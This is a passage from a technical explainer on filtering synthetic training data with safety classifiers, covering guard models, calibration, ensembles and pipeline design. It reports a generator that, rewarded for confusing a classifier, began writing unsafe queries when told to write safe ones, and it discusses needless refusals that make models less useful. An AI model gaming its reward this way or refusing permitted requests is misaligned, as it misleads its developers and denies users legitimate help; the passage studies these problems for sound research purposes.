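A general model can classify text from a prompt without further training, and adding a category means adding a paragraph to the prompt. Mendu and colleagues labeled web pages this way with GPT-4o. The drawbacks are price and that some commercial models don't return a score. GPT-4 returned only a label, so Inan and colleagues could not compare it with Llama Guard across thresholds.

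Zentropi's *Our Birthday Present to the Trust & Safety Community* (2026) lists prices for several models and the company's own measure of how closely each follows a supplied policy. The last column below applies those prices to a billion tokens, or roughly a million 500-token conversations, each with a 500-token policy. These figures exclude any extra charge for the text the model writes.

| Model | Policy-following score | Price per million tokens | Cost of a billion tokens |
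|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.777 | $2.50 | $2,500 |
| CoPE-B-S1 (Zentropi) | 0.766 | $0.01 | $10 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.724 | $0.03 | $30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.516 | $5.00 | $5,000 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.045 | $0.18 | $180 |

Zentropi is advertising its own model here, so the model's high ranking deserves some suspicion. Llama Guard 4's very low score does fit its design, since Meta trained it on one fixed set of categories. The most expensive model in the table follows policies less closely than an open model that costs less than a hundredth as much.

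Reasoning models work through the policy in writing before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models of this kind, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Both are based on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool that OpenAI trained by rewarding it for matching human experts' verdicts. The announcement contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which are not given the policy and have to infer it from labelled examples.

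OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two models with general models given the same policies. In OpenAI's internal test, a model had to apply several policies to each text, and its answer counted as correct only if every verdict was right.

| Model | All verdicts right | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
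| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The figures in the first column understate accuracy on individual policies. For example, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 47% of the time. The extra training helped much more on this internal test than on the two public ones, perhaps because the internal test used OpenAI's own policies and human labels, which probably resemble the training material.

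OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of total compute in some recent launches. To reduce this, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out texts that might be relevant and sends only those to the reasoning model. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers can read the reasoning to see how the model interpreted a rule, but OpenAI warns that it can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the supplied policy.

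Newer models are designed to follow any policy without the long reasoning. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model from Mistral. The developer writes the rule as a question, such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the model answers "yes" or "no" in one token. The score comes from the same formula as before, with the logits for "yes" and "no" in place of "unsafe" and "safe". On policies that differed from those in its training data, Shieldstral had an F1 score of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard.

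Mistral built Shieldstral partly to screen its own fine-tuning data, according to Ponak's *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community*. (ROOST is a nonprofit that supports open safety tools.) Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* says the model runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. But a developer with ten rules has to ask it ten questions about each text. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) introduces PolicyLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model that avoids this by scoring several categories in one pass.

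| Design | What it writes for each verdict | How to add a category |
|---|---|---|
| Guard model trained on one policy (Llama Guard 4) | a few tokens, from a small model | edit the prompt, with uncertain effect, or label examples and retrain |
| General model with a policy prompt (GPT-5.4) | usually a short answer, from a large model | edit the prompt |
| Reasoning model (gpt-oss-safeguard) | a long chain of reasoning, then a verdict | edit the policy |
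| Small model trained to follow any policy (Shieldstral) | one token per question | write another question |

Most of the open safety models released in 2026 accept a custom policy, as Ponak notes, but it is hard to tell whether they follow it. A model can do well on a benchmark because the benchmark's rules match what it learned in training, yet fail when a developer's rules differ. In ROOST's own tests, Shieldstral did better with detailed policies than with terse ones. Developers who don't want to write a detailed policy from scratch can start from a published one, such as the prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

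### Where the classifier's own labels come from

A fine-tuned classifier learns to reproduce the labels in its training data, including the mistakes. For the first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write a mixture of compliant replies and refusals. Meta's in-house red team (staff who test models by attacking them) then labelled all 13,997 prompts and responses by hand. The categories were very uneven, with 3,915 prompts for criminal planning and only 89 for suicide and self-harm. About a quarter of the examples went into the test set, which left roughly 67 self-harm prompts for training.

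Meta has kept the training data for its Llama Guard models private, as *AEGIS2.0* points out, so outsiders cannot check the labels. Llama Guard 4 reuses training data from Llama Guard 3, so errors in that data could carry over.

In *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh and colleagues combined human labels with labels written by language models. Twelve annotators made 86,736 judgements, at least three for each item, and agreed with one another about 74% of the time. A majority vote set each conversation's label, and replies in "safe" conversations were also labelled "safe". A reply in an "unsafe" conversation could still be a good refusal, so three general models (Mixtral 8x22B, Mistral NeMo and Gemma 2 27B) labelled it separately by majority vote.

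The researchers chose these three models and their prompts by checking how closely the resulting labels matched those of WildGuard, an existing guard model whose licence prevented them from using it directly. According to the same paper, GPT-4 generated 85% of WildGuard's training data. The reply labels in *AEGIS2.0* may therefore reflect some of GPT-4's tendencies, although GPT-4 did not label any of the replies.

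Calvi and colleagues relied on models even more to build Shieldstral. They collected 45.2 million text samples from public datasets, had an open language model recheck the labels, and deleted samples where the model and the dataset disagreed. This removes many labelling mistakes, but it also removes examples that the dataset labelled correctly and the model got wrong. Some of those are probably the difficult cases from which a classifier would learn most.

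Another 4.4 million samples came from a generator, a language model that was given a harmless text and two similar categories and told to rewrite the text so that it violated only one of them. Each rewritten text went into the training data twice, once with a question about the violated category and the answer "yes", and once with a question about the other category and the answer "no". On a validation set of unfamiliar policies, F1 was 61.1% with the public data alone and 84.4% with the generated samples added. The labels for these samples come from the instructions to the generator, so a sample has the wrong label whenever the generator did not follow them.

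*HaloGuard 1.0* also starts from the policy and generates a harmless counterpart for every harmful subcategory, with the same topic and vocabulary but a different intent. Its developers warn that freely generated prompts tend to be clean and uniform, which can make a classifier look more accurate than it will be on real messages. They imitate the style of real text to reduce this problem.

### Combining several classifiers

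The AILuminate benchmark from MLCommons uses several models to judge each chatbot reply. Ghosh and colleagues compare these models to a jury in *AILUMINATE*, and explain that a single off-the-shelf judge might favour chatbots from its own developer. Some of the judges are guard models fine-tuned for the benchmark, and others are general models with a policy prompt. For the fine-tuning data, three human raters labelled each prompt and reply as violating or nonviolating, and the majority decided the label.

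MLCommons also adjusts each judge's verdicts according to how uncertain the judge is. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

The sum runs over the two classes, safe and unsafe. In the earlier example, p(unsafe) was about 0.27 and p(safe) about 0.73. Using natural logarithms, which give entropy in nats, H = 0.27 × 1.31 + 0.73 × 0.31, or about 0.58 nats. The maximum for two classes is 0.69, when the scores are equal, so this judge's output favours "safe" but is very uncertain. A p(unsafe) of 0.01 would give an entropy of only 0.06.

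Ghosh and colleagues do not give the exact rule, but a simple version would accept a "safe" verdict only if its entropy is below 0.5 nats. The example would then be classified as unsafe. With only two classes, this rule has the same effect as lowering the threshold on p(unsafe) to 0.2, because a "safe" verdict has an entropy of 0.5 nats when p(unsafe) is almost exactly 0.2.

The rule for combining the judges' verdicts matters as much as the individual thresholds. Suppose three judges make independent errors, each missing 20% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagging 5% of safe ones. The table shows the results of three such rules on a batch of 10,000 texts, 200 of them unsafe.

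| Rule | Unsafe texts missed | Safe texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 40 | 490 |
| Flag if at least two judges object | about 21 | about 71 |
| Flag if any judge objects | about 2 | about 1,398 |

A majority vote among models reduces both misses and false alarms. Flagging a text whenever any one model flags it almost eliminates misses but produces far more false alarms. In practice, combining models helps less than this, because models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

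MLCommons keeps the judges' identities and its rule for combining their verdicts secret so that nobody can use the ensemble as a filter to get a perfect grade. It says it chose the rule mainly for a low false-safe rate and consistent results between runs. The resulting false-unsafe rate is high, so the benchmark probably counts more violations than there really are. This has a limited effect on the grades, because most of them depend on a comparison with reference models that the same judges graded just as strictly. A data filter has no such comparison, and each false-unsafe verdict removes a good example from the developer's data.

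### Why the score is not a probability of harm

A score of 0.91 looks like a 91% chance that the text is harmful. It would at least be a 91% chance that the verdict is right if the classifier were well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matched how often it was correct. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this for nine guard models on 12 datasets. They sorted the verdicts into bins by confidence, compared each bin's average confidence with the share of verdicts that were right, and averaged the gaps:

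ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

ECE is the expected calibration error, n_m is the number of verdicts in bin m, and N is the total number of verdicts. Suppose a classifier gives 800 verdicts with an average confidence of 98%, and 85% of them are right. It gives another 200 with an average confidence of 70%, and 65% of those are right. Its ECE is 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 5, or 11.4 percentage points.

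That happens to match the best average Liu and colleagues found for judging replies, which came from MD-Judge. Llama Guard 3 averaged 24.0% on replies and 16.1% on prompts. The usual problem was overconfidence. On the prompts from one test set, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most verdicts with over 90% confidence. These models date from 2024 or earlier. Mistral calls Shieldstral's scores calibrated, but the main results in *Shieldstral* are F1 scores at a threshold of 0.5, which do not test calibration.

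The error also depended on which model had written the reply. For Llama Guard 3, it ranged from 17.1% on replies from Qwen to 36.5% on replies from Koala. A developer who switches to a new generator may therefore need a new threshold, even if the classifier and the policy stay the same.

A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a constant chosen on labelled examples. If the constant is 2, logits of 2 and 1 become 1 and 0.5, and the score rises from 0.27 to 0.38. This makes the classifier less confident but leaves the examples in the same order, so a developer who removes the highest-scoring 2% of a dataset will remove the same texts as before. A developer who used a threshold of 0.2 can get the same result by raising it to 0.33. Liu and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked better for replies and contextual calibration worked better for prompts.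 Contextual calibration estimates the model's general bias towards one of the words and needs no labelled examples.

Calibration on a benchmark may not hold for a real dataset, because benchmarks and classifier training sets contain a much larger share of harmful text. About 48% of the prompts that Inan and colleagues labelled were unsafe, compared with only 2% of the invented batch of 10,000 neighbour disputes. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on data that is half unsafe and gives the poisoned-meat conversation its score of 0.91, the odds that the verdict is right are about 10 to 1 in that data. In the batch, safe texts outnumber unsafe ones by 49 to 1, which cuts the odds to about 0.2 to 1, or a probability of 17%. This assumes that safe texts have the same distribution of scores in both sets, which is rarely quite true. To find out what 0.91 means in their own data, developers have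 to read a sample of texts that score about 0.91 and count how many are unsafe.

Even then, the count gives only the chance that a reader would label a text unsafe under the policy, and doesn't measure how much the text would harm a student model trained on it.

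## Where does the filter sit in a data-generation pipeline, and what happens to flagged examples?

A developer who generates conversations usually runs the safety classifier twice, first on the prompts and then on the responses. A typical pipeline has seven steps:

1. A generator writes prompts.
2. The classifier labels the prompts, and the developer keeps the kind that the dataset needs.
3. A generator, often the same model, writes a response to each remaining prompt.
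4. The classifier labels the responses.
5. A program removes duplicates.
6. People audit a random sample of the kept and removed examples.
7. The student trains on what is left.

The first classification comes early because responses take much longer to generate than prompts. For *Magpie*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) generated three million prompt-response pairs on a server with four graphics cards. The prompts took about an hour and a half and the responses took 50 hours, so a developer who plans to drop a prompt should do it before step 3.

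Some developers remove duplicates before classification so that the classifier has fewer prompts to process, but two prompts can have similar wording and opposite intentions. *AprielGuard* describes dropping any new record that is too close to an existing one in meaning (a similarity above 0.7 using an embedding model, which turns texts into comparable lists of numbers) or in wording (an overlap score above 0.9). "How do I poison a dog?" and "How do I treat a poisoned dog?" might well count as duplicates under the first test. If the program keeps only the first question and the classifier then removes it, the dataset loses both. Removing duplicates after classification, separately among the safe and unsafe prompts, avoids this but requires more classifier calls.

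ServiceNow also added typing errors, paraphrases and number-for-letter spellings to AprielGuard's examples after removing duplicates. If it had added them first, the duplicate filter would probably have deleted many of the new variants.

### Why the prompt and the response need separate verdicts

| Prompt | Response | Verdicts (prompt, response) | Usual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| harmless question | helpful answer | safe, safe | keep |
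| harmful request | refusal | unsafe, safe | keep |
| harmful request | harmful answer | unsafe, unsafe | remove or rewrite |
| harmless question | harmful answer | safe, unsafe | remove or rewrite |
| harmless question | needless refusal | safe, safe | remove, if something detects it |

A filter that gives each prompt-response pair a single verdict can't distinguish refusals of harmful requests from harmful answers, so it deletes both. A filter that judges only the response keeps the refusals, but the developer then doesn't know how many of the pairs marked safe contain harmful requests.

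The classifier still has to see the prompt when it judges the response. For example, "About two tablespoons, mixed into the food" is fine if the prompt asked how to give a dog fish oil, but harmful if it asked how to poison the dog.

Llama Guard needs two calls to judge both a prompt and its response. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA model that labels both in a single output. AprielGuard checks whether the user's message is an attempt to manipulate the assistant and whether the assistant's reply is harmful. The model's training data includes 40,383 conversations that contain an attack, and in 13,482 of them the reply is safe.

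Catching the unnecessary refusals in the last row of the table requires another tool. A safety classifier will pass a refusal to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because the refusal contains nothing unsafe, but a student model trained on many such refusals will become less useful.

### IBM's pipeline from policy to training pair

The Granite.Trust pipeline from Baracaldo and colleagues at IBM uses both verdicts. It begins with a policy file that lists what a reply may and cannot contain for each risk. One sample policy is for a chatbot in a place that prohibits alcohol. The chatbot's replies cannot contain recipes with alcohol or recommendations for bars, but they may suggest non-alcoholic drinks.

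In the first stage, a template turns the policy into instructions for a generator. The generator then writes questions meant to provoke a violation, such as a request for a mojito recipe. It also receives a few example questions, chosen at random in each round to add variety. In the second stage, a program removes questions whose wording is too close to the examples or to each other.

The first safety check comes in the third stage, where Granite Guardian, IBM's guard model, labels each question under the policy and the pipeline keeps only the *unsafe* ones. The mojito question is unsafe under the alcohol policy, so the developer wants it, but an ordinary hazard taxonomy would treat it as safe and this stage would discard it. In the fourth stage, a generator writes a refusal to each remaining question, guided by the list of permitted content. In the fifth, Granite Guardian labels the refusals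 and the pipeline keeps only the *safe* ones. The whole process repeats until there are enough pairs.

An ordinary filter lets harmful text through when the classifier mislabels it as safe. IBM's third stage keeps the unsafe prompts, so it instead lets through harmless questions mislabeled as unsafe, which the pipeline then pairs with refusals. The fifth stage doesn't catch these mistakes because the refusals themselves are safe.

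Suppose the generator writes 10,000 questions, of which 6,000 violate the policy, and the classifier misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The pipeline keeps the flagged questions, 4,800 violating and 200 harmless, so 4% of the pairs teach the student to refuse a harmless question. If the generator often refuses to write violating questions and only 1,000 of the 10,000 violate the policy, the pipeline keeps 800 violating questions and 450 harmless ones, and that share rises to 36%.

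Baracaldo and colleagues found that open models had trouble writing malicious questions for some risks and wrote harmless ones instead. Their earlier pipeline, which had no policy, let these harmless questions through without warning. The new pipeline made the problem easier to notice, and they responded by adding more example questions to the generator's prompt. They also report that the new pipeline filtered out benign questions that resembled malicious ones, but they don't give the number of questions or replies removed at each stage.

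### When the developer wants the unsafe text

Training a safety classifier requires harmful examples with correct labels. ServiceNow used a language model and keyword checks to find and discard refusals and safe texts in AprielGuard's training data. False-unsafe errors are again the damaging ones, because a harmless text that the check mistakes for harmful enters the training data with the label "unsafe".

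In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) describe a similar project at Apple. They generated half a million safe user queries with ordinary models and half a million unsafe ones with uncensored models. They first labeled each query according to the instruction given to the generator, so they treated these labels as provisional.

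A later experiment shows why this was wise. They rewarded a generator for writing queries that were hard for their classifier to label. The generator soon began writing unsafe queries when told to write safe ones, and vice versa. This made the classifier's labels look wrong and earned the generator a high reward.

To check the labels, Ilin and colleagues had several language models judge each example and took a majority vote. They then compared the vote with the original label:

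| Original label | Majority vote | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | keep |
| safe | unsafe, with confidence above a threshold | remove |
| safe | unsafe, with lower confidence | keep |
| unsafe | unsafe | keep |
| unsafe | safe, at any confidence | remove |

The rule keeps an unsafe label only if most judges confirm it, but it can keep a safe label that most judges reject. The third row is a little odd because the paper's general description of the method excludes any example whose label lacks majority support. If a developer follows the detailed rules, some borderline harmful queries will stay in the data as examples of safe text. The result also depends on the judges' stated confidence, which is often too high in guard models.

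Ilin and colleagues don't report how many examples the vote removed or how much it helped. They do report results for another filter, which kept synthetic queries only if their embeddings were close to those of real ones. This filter raised their classifier's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.77 on ToxicChat, the set of real chatbot prompts. The real queries used for comparison also came from ToxicChat, so the gain may be smaller on other data.

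Requiring a unanimous verdict is stricter than taking a majority vote. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) describes building a test set of unsafe web passages by having gpt-oss-120b judge each passage eight times with different random seeds and keeping only those with eight "unsafe" verdicts. This should leave few harmless passages in the set, but it also excludes borderline ones, and repeated runs can't correct a mistake the model makes every time.

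### Magpie, a dataset with safety labels but no safety filter

The *Magpie* datasets are an early, well-documented case in which the developers measured safety but did not filter for it. A chat model normally receives a user's message between an opening and a closing marker. Xu and colleagues gave Meta's Llama 3 only the opening marker, and the model wrote a plausible user message. They then sent this message back to the model as a normal request and saved the response. The method needs no seeds, so it avoids one of the main ways toxic content gets into synthetic data.

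The smaller version of Llama 3 produced three million pairs, called Magpie-Air, and the larger one produced a million, called Magpie-Pro. Xu and colleagues then ran Llama Guard 2 on both datasets.

| Llama Guard 2 category | Magpie-Air | Approximate pairs in Magpie-Air | Magpie-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised advice | 0.636% | 19,080 | 0.446% |
| Nonviolent crimes | 0.073% | 2,190 | 0.049% |
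| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.038% | 1,140 | 0.014% |
| Intellectual property | 0.026% | 780 | 0.074% |
| Privacy | 0.022% | 660 | 0.015% |
| Sexual content | 0.009% | 270 | 0.011% |
| Sex-related crimes | 0.003% | 90 | 0.002% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.002% | 60 | 0.004% |
| Violent crimes | 0.001% | 30 | 0.001% |
| Hate | 0.001% | 30 | 0.001% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 0.000% | fewer than 15 | 0.000% |
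| Others | 0.062% | 1,860 | 0.036% |
| All flagged | 0.873% | 26,190 | 0.653% |

Violent crimes, hate, self-harm and sexual content together make up about 0.013% of Magpie-Air, or roughly 390 pairs in three million. Specialised advice accounts for nearly three quarters of everything flagged. The million instructions from Zhu and colleagues showed a similar pattern, although they were generated by a different method and classified with a later version of Llama Guard.

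The real amount of harmful text could be higher or lower than these figures. If Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 0.5% of safe pairs, those errors would account for about 15,000 of the 26,190 flags. It may also have missed some harmful pairs, particularly since Meta made both the generator and the classifier, and the two models might fail to recognize the same kinds of harm. The percentages don't separate harmful requests from harmful responses, so some flagged pairs may contain good refusals.

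Xu and colleagues published eight measures that users could combine into their own filters, along with several ready-made combinations. The measures are the lengths of the prompt and response, the type of task, the prompt's quality and difficulty, its distance from the nearest similar prompt, and two scores from a reward model, which rates how good a response is. None concerns safety, and some could make a dataset less safe by removing refusals. They list refusals among the low-quality responses that the reward score can remove, and most of the ready-made filters keep the longest responses, while refusals tend to be short.

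This probably matters little for *Magpie*, which contains few harmful requests. In a dataset with many such requests, the same settings could delete the refusals and keep the detailed harmful answers. Developers who run a quality filter after the safety filter should count the refusals again before training.

### Removing a flagged example

The simplest response to a flagged example is to delete it. The developer can then generate a replacement, though a prompt that led to a harmful response once may do so again. Developers also have to decide how much to delete, and deleting more doesn't always make the student model safer.

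*Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports an experiment with Tulu 3, an open collection of post-training data that contains little overtly harmful text. The researchers used a language model to rank the examples by how unsafe they looked, then trained a small Llama model after removing different amounts. Attacks got a harmful answer from the trained model 38% of the time with nothing removed, 35% after removing the worst 10%, and 39% after removing 20%. The researchers attribute the rise to the filter running out of harmful examples by about 10% and starting to delete harmless-looking ones that supported safe behaviour.

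The differences are small and each figure is uncertain by about 1.5 percentage points, so the judge may have made little difference at any setting. The paper's own method did better. It uses the gradients from training, which show how an example changes the model, to trace unsafe behaviour back to particular examples. Removing 20% of the data this way lowered the attack success rate to 30%, but removing 40% brought it back up to 39%. The text a classifier rates worst may therefore not be the text that does the most damage in training.

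### Rewriting it

A developer can instead keep the prompt and replace the bad response. *GR-SAP* compares this directly with deletion. It aims to stop a chat model from losing its safety training when a developer fine-tunes it on an unrelated task, such as mathematics. The researchers had each model write harmful requests on 38 topics, from animal abuse to copyright, and then answer them. They removed requests that were oddly worded, duplicated or irrelevant, and used the guard model WildGuard to find unsafe answers, which typically made up less than 10% of the data.

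In one version, the researchers deleted the pairs with unsafe answers. In the other, they sent each of those requests back to the model with a note that it was harmful and an instruction to refuse, then replaced the old answer with the refusal. The paper calls this "revision", although the model writes a new answer rather than editing the old one. The researchers then mixed the safety data with data for five ordinary tasks, at a ratio of one to nine, and fine-tuned the models on each mixture.

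The table gives the average share of answers to harmful test requests that WildGuard labelled unsafe after fine-tuning.

| Safety data in the mixture | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| Unfiltered pairs | 5.91% | 0.55% |
| Pairs with filtered requests | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| The same, with unsafe answers deleted | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| The same, with unsafe answers replaced by refusals | 0.58% | 0.50% |

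For Llama 3, replacing the unsafe answers with refusals worked far better than deleting them. For OLMo 2, which rarely gave unsafe answers, the choice made almost no difference. The researchers argue that the model's existing training fails on the flagged requests, so learning to refuse them teaches it more than further examples of requests it already refuses. Performance on ordinary tasks changed little. The largest drop was on a set of maths word problems, where Llama 3 scored 67.2% with deletion and 65.3% with replacement.

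Rewriting may not explain all of the improvement, because the researchers also sampled the rewritten pairs more heavily, making them half of the safety data where there were enough of them. An experiment with the rewritten pairs at their natural frequency would have separated the two effects. WildGuard also selected the answers for rewriting and graded the final models, so the student models may partly have learned to avoid what WildGuard flags.

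A rewritten answer can also be worse than the original. One of the paper's examples of a hazardous answer is Llama 3 agreeing to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many policies would allow this, but the rewriting step would replace it with a refusal. The experiment measured harmful answers and task accuracy, and neither measure would show that a student model had become less likely to help novelists.

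*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's paper on one of its open models, describes a pipeline that keeps harmful prompts and chooses a type of response for each one before any model writes it. The pipeline makes this choice after small classifiers check the prompt for signs such as a risk of self-harm or hidden instructions. The response might offer a helpline, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer only the harmless part of the request. A model writes some reasoning about the request and then the response, and a safety classifier removes any responses that are still unsafe. The earlier *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a simpler version, in which templates for self-harm prompts encourage suicide prevention. Choosing the response type first should leave fewer answers to repair and avoids giving every difficult prompt the same refusal.

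It may also help to tell the generator what went wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, planted known failures in synthetic data and compared ways of recovering the rejected examples. Diagnosing each failure and using the diagnosis to regenerate the example recovered more than retrying did. They were looking for claims that the source text didn't support, so the result may not carry over to toxic content. But a safety classifier that outputs the violated category already provides part of the diagnosis.

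### Tagging it or sending it to a person

Tagging means keeping the example and recording the verdict. If the verdict is in a separate column, each user of the dataset can apply a different threshold, and the data doesn't have to be regenerated when the policy changes. The tag has no effect unless a later step uses it. A developer can also put a marker in the text itself, so that the student learns to associate it with harmful content and the developer can later steer the student away from writing such content. The student still learns the content, so this is a poor choice for material like instructions for a weapon. In a dataset like AprielGuard's, the tag is the label the student is trained to predict.

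People can't read every flagged example in a large dataset, so developers send them only some of the disputed ones. *DT-Guard* (2026) describes doing this with 1.92 million examples from existing safety datasets, which the developers used to train a guard model. They kept an example if a language model's label matched the original. If the labels differed, the model GLM-5.1 judged the example three more times. If all three verdicts agreed on a new label, human experts reviewed the correction, and the developers dropped the example if the experts rejected it.

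The process kept 1.12 million examples, or 58%. The experts reviewed only cases in which the model consistently disagreed with the original label. This used their time efficiently, but they never saw examples where the model agreed with a wrong label. Finding those requires an audit that also samples the undisputed examples.

These options work well together. A pipeline can delete harmful answers to harmless questions, rewrite harmful answers to harmful requests, and send cases where the classifiers disagree to human reviewers. Specialised advice may need only a tag, because so much of it is harmless.

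### What developers report about their filters

To judge a filtered dataset, readers need to know which classifier the developer used, what policy and threshold it applied, and how much data it removed. Published descriptions often leave out some of this.

| Pipeline | Classifier | Share flagged or removed | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Magpie* (Air) | Llama Guard 2 | 0.87% flagged | no safety filter in the published settings |
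| *GR-SAP* | WildGuard | typically under 10% of responses flagged | replaced with refusals |
| Granite.Trust | Granite Guardian 3.3 | not given | removed |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* safety data | not named | not given | removed |

The percentages can't be compared directly, because GR-SAP's requests are deliberately harmful and *Magpie*'s are mostly ordinary. Even on the same data, the choice of classifier can change the figure severalfold. *No Safe Dose* reports that four classifiers flagged between 1.21% and 12.76% of the same 7.94 million images. In *GR-SAP*, WildGuard labelled as unsafe 31.4% of Mistral's answers to one set of harmful requests, while Llama Guard 3 labelled 8.9%.

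## How often is the classifier wrong, and on what?

If WildGuard labels 31.4% of a set of answers unsafe and Llama Guard 3 labels 8.9% of the same set unsafe, they disagree on at least 22% of the answers. Finding out which is right requires labeling a sample by hand. In two 2026 evaluations that used hand labels, ready-made guard models classified 45% to 85% of examples correctly. Accuracy is a poor guide to how well a filter will work, though, because a classifier can get most examples right while missing nearly all of the harmful ones.

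### Accuracy on recent tests

Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, combined nine existing safety datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. It has 32,460 examples, about half of them unsafe, relabelled under 15 categories. They ran several guard models on its test portion without further training them.

| Guard model | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 45.1% | 25.2% |
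| Llama Guard 3 8B | 70.0% | 69.9% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 68.1% | 75.1% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 52.1% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 66.5% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 76.1% | 80.2% |

Some of these errors are really differences in what counts as unsafe. GuardZoo includes categories such as unsafe actions by AI agents, which an older guard model may not have been trained to detect. Larger models aren't reliably better. Llama Guard 3 improved a great deal with size, Qwen3Guard improved little beyond 4 billion parameters, and the largest of the three ShieldGemma models did worst.

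Training the models on GuardZoo's own labels raised accuracy to between 87% and 89%. Mo and colleagues then tested some of the retrained models on two held-back datasets, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. Qwen3Guard 8B's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 81.5%, but its F1 fell much further, from 91.3% to 36.9%. These figures imply that at most about a quarter of the held-back examples were unsafe, so the model could miss most of the unsafe ones and still classify about four in five examples correctly. Llama Guard 3 8B did better, with an F1 of 66.1%. A developer who retrains a classifier on one generator's output and then changes generators could see a similar drop in F1, and wouldn't notice it from accuracy alone.

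The best recent figures come from a developer's test of its own model. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that its 0.8-billion-parameter classifier, which judges only prompts, averages a false-unsafe rate of 4.3% and a false-safe rate of 9.5% over seven public benchmarks. The developer attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the benchmarks.

### What happens when harm is rare

Even seemingly small error rates like these produce many mistakes in a large dataset where nearly everything is safe. In a million synthetic examples, 1% of them unsafe, a classifier with a false-safe rate of 10% and a false-unsafe rate of 2% would miss 1,000 unsafe examples and wrongly flag 19,800 safe ones.

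- Of the 10,000 unsafe examples, it flags 9,000 and misses 1,000.
- Of the 990,000 safe examples, it wrongly flags 2%, or 19,800.
- It therefore flags 28,800 examples, and 9,000 / 28,800, or 31%, are truly unsafe.
- It keeps 971,200 examples, of which 1,000 are unsafe, a residual rate of about 0.1%.

The filter cut the share of unsafe examples by a factor of ten, but more than two thirds of the examples it deleted were safe. With HaloGuard's reported rates instead of the invented ones, the share of unsafe examples left after filtering would still be 0.1%, but the filter would flag 51,620 examples, only 18% of them unsafe.

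Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The amounts depend on the classifier, but a simple model shows the general pattern. In this model, the scores of safe and unsafe texts form two bell curves of the same width, with the unsafe curve further to the right. A false-unsafe rate of 2% and a false-safe rate of 10% put the centers of the curves about 3.3 standard deviations apart. Moving the threshold then gives the other rows of this table, again for a million examples, 10,000 of them unsafe.

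| False-unsafe rate | False-safe rate | Safe examples lost | Unsafe examples kept | Precision | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 99,000 | 200 | 9% | 0.02% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 49,500 | 455 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 2% | 10% | 19,800 | 1,000 | 31% | 0.10% |
| 1% | 16% | 9,900 | 1,565 | 46% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 990 | 4,032 | 86% | 0.41% |

Going from the third row to the first removes 800 more unsafe examples, but it also removes 79,200 more safe ones, about 99 for each additional unsafe one. That may be worthwhile when the unsafe examples are instructions for making a weapon, but it may not be when they are mild insults.

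Real datasets can produce fewer false flags than this arithmetic suggests. Llama Guard 2 flagged 0.87% of the three million pairs in Magpie-Air, so even if every flag was a mistake, its false-unsafe rate on that data was below 1%. Benchmarks give higher rates partly because their makers include many safe examples that look dangerous. Most ordinary generated text is about topics such as spreadsheets and holiday plans, which hardly any classifier would flag. The number of flags doesn't put a similar limit on the false-safe rate, because it doesn't include the unsafe pairs that the classifier missed.

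### The hardest categories

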